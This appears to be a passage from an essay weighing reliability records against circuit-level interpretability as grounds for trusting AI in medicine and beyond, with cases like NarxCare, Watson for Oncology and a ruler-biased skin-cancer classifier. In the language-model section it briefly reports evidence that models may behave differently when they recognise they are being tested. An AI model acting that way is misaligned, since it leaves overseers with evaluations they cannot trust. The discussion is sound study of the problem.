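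In another of Durán's cases, an indicator was missing altogether. The NarxCare system wrongly flagged a patient as a drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán recommends that physicians and other relevant communities scrutinise critical outputs like this one.

These responses are sensible once someone has noticed the problem. People who know that the program measures mouths can easily foresee trouble with masks. But when a network has developed its own method of recognising faces, people may not know which changes in the world should make them suspend their trust.

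### Reliable for which cases?

A claim of reliability is always about some class of cases, and someone has to choose that class. Suppose a face-recognition system is correct for 99% of people without masks and 60% of people with them. If one traveller in ten wears a mask, its overall accuracy is 95.1%, which is wrong for both groups. A border guard who knows that masks matter can use the right figure for each traveller, but one who doesn't may never record who was wearing a mask.

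Experience can sometimes settle the choice without any insight into the mechanism. Durán describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, as successful in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local clinicians' judgement. People discovered this by comparing answers, but only after the system had reached those countries. Disagreement with local clinicians also does not prove the system was wrong.

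In another case that Durán discusses, a network predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for each patient. It gave people with asthma low risk scores, which fitted the hospital data. A likely reason is that asthmatic patients had received different, probably more intensive, care. The network could then reliably predict what happens to patients under existing care, but be dangerous as a guide to who can safely go without that care. More data from the same hospitals would only confirm the low scores.

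To see the danger, a doctor has to know that asthma lowers the score and why asthmatic patients did well. The doctor can find out that asthma lowers the score by changing one entry in a patient's record and running the network again. But the reason asthmatic patients did well is a fact about hospitals, which no circuit contains. Knowing the mechanism can therefore help people choose the right class of cases, but here they would need to know very little of it, and they would also need the fact about hospitals.

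The reliabilist can also say that understanding a few circuits lets us predict the network's behavior on only a few inputs, and that even those predictions can fail because of a hidden exception or interference from the rest of the network. A test on randomly chosen cases at least includes the effects of everything the network does, whether or not anyone understands it.

### Trusting a justifiable model

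Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people can trust a model that nobody can explain if it is reliable and its use is justifiable. They suggest that using a model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for the way it distributes expected benefits and harms. They compare such a model to paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. People trust such drugs because of clinical trials and because they believe that the institutions that approve the drugs want to protect patients.

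They also argue that understanding is not enough for trust. A simple algorithm for allocating donated organs might be fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the algorithm would trust it less.

This example supports insight more than Babic and colleagues allow, because a person who read the rule would see the fault at once, while a record of outcomes might never reveal it. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 patients drive red sports cars and the rule lowers their chance of an organ from 50% to 45%. Together they would receive nine organs on average instead of ten, and nobody would notice.

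The paracetamol comparison works best for systems with one well-defined use. Trials test a drug at particular doses and for particular conditions, and doctors do not assume it will work beyond those. Even with paracetamol, partial knowledge of a mechanism helps to set the limits of trust. Doctors understand fairly well how an overdose damages the liver, which helps them decide who should avoid the drug or take less.

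Babic and colleagues are right that explaining a model does not settle whether people should use it. Durán and Jongsma similarly distinguish between believing a result and acting on it. If a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby, some doctors will give antibiotics immediately, while others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Neither a better record of accuracy nor a circuit explanation would end this disagreement.

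### A skin-cancer classifier and a language model

The skin-cancer classifier is close to an ideal case for the reliabilist. A laboratory can check an answer by examining the tissue, and dermatologists can often judge the picture themselves. A hospital can test the classifier on its own patients, across different cameras and skin colours, and keep recording the classifier's mistakes once it is in use. If the results are good, waiting for someone to explain the network would probably do patients more harm than good.

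Insight could still reveal a condition that the tests had missed. Suppose doctors at the hospitals that supplied the training pictures usually put a ruler beside moles that worried them, and the classifier learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. It would do well on new patients from those hospitals but could miss cancers at a clinic that never used rulers. The clinic would learn of this risk in advance if it saw a circuit in which a ruler feature raises the cancer score.

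A heatmap might reveal the same thing with much less work, and researchers could confirm it by covering the rulers and repeating the test. Circuits would be more useful if the classifier relied on something a heatmap cannot easily show, such as the overall tint of the photograph. They would also help if nobody had thought of rulers as a possible problem.

A general language model is a harder case for both sides. People use it for tasks that its developers never tested, and often nobody can establish whether its answer was right. A good record on arithmetic is little evidence that its legal advice is reliable. Companies also replace their models so often that it is hard to build up a long history of use. Recent evidence suggests that models may behave differently when they are being tested. If so, test results are not a fair sample of ordinary behaviour, and running more tests of the same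 kind would not correct the bias.

Insight could in principle help here, because researchers might find out whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. But they cannot explain enough of any large model to rely on this, and an explanation of one refusal does not show how the model will respond to the next request. Circuit studies also go out of date when a new model is released.

People can have good grounds for trusting a language model with a particular job, such as sorting customer complaints that staff will read anyway. For now, those grounds come mostly from the model's record on that job. Neither a model's record nor a set of circuits found in it currently justifies trusting it in general.

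### Circuit evidence as one indicator

Someone partly convinced by both arguments could treat circuit evidence as one indicator of reliability among others. Durán and Jongsma suggest something similar when they say that transparency can contribute to the reliability of medical AI. They even call transparency necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim in the same article that computational reliabilism does not require it. They do not say how transparency would combine with the other indicators.

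To be worth using, circuit evidence would have to help people predict, before any tests are run, when a network will fail. Suppose researchers consider 200 new conditions, such as different cameras or unusual ways of wording a request, and tests later show that 20 of them cause serious errors. Someone who predicted no failures would be right 90% of the time, so the share of correct predictions is a poor measure. A better one counts how many of the failures the researchers predicted and how many of their warnings were false.

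Say they use circuits to flag 30 conditions, and 15 of those cause errors. They have caught three quarters of the failures, and half their warnings were right, whereas only about a tenth of conditions chosen at random would cause errors. That would be a very good reason to test the flagged conditions first. But 5 of the 170 conditions they considered safe, or about 3%, would also cause errors. That error rate might be acceptable for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but a hospital could not use it as a reason to skip testing. How accurate the predictions must be depends on how much harm a missed failure would do.

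Circuits would also have to add something to methods that take less work. A second group could spend the same amount of time predicting failures from ordinary tests and heatmaps. If it caught the same 15 failures, the circuit work would have added nothing. If it caught only 12, including 4 that the first group had missed, the two groups together would catch 19 of the 20, and using both methods would make sense.

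So far the evidence is mainly individual successes, such as the correct prediction about nested brackets in long lists. These successes show that circuits can yield useful predictions, but not how often predictions from circuits are wrong.

The most relevant comparison with simpler methods is still a 2025 study by a Google DeepMind team, which found sparse autoencoders useful mainly for making unexpected discoveries. The study tested features rather than whole circuits, and it did not measure how well anyone could predict failures under new conditions. If circuits follow the same pattern, they will be most useful for suggesting conditions that nobody has thought to test, and ordinary tests will still be needed to show whether the network is reliable under them.
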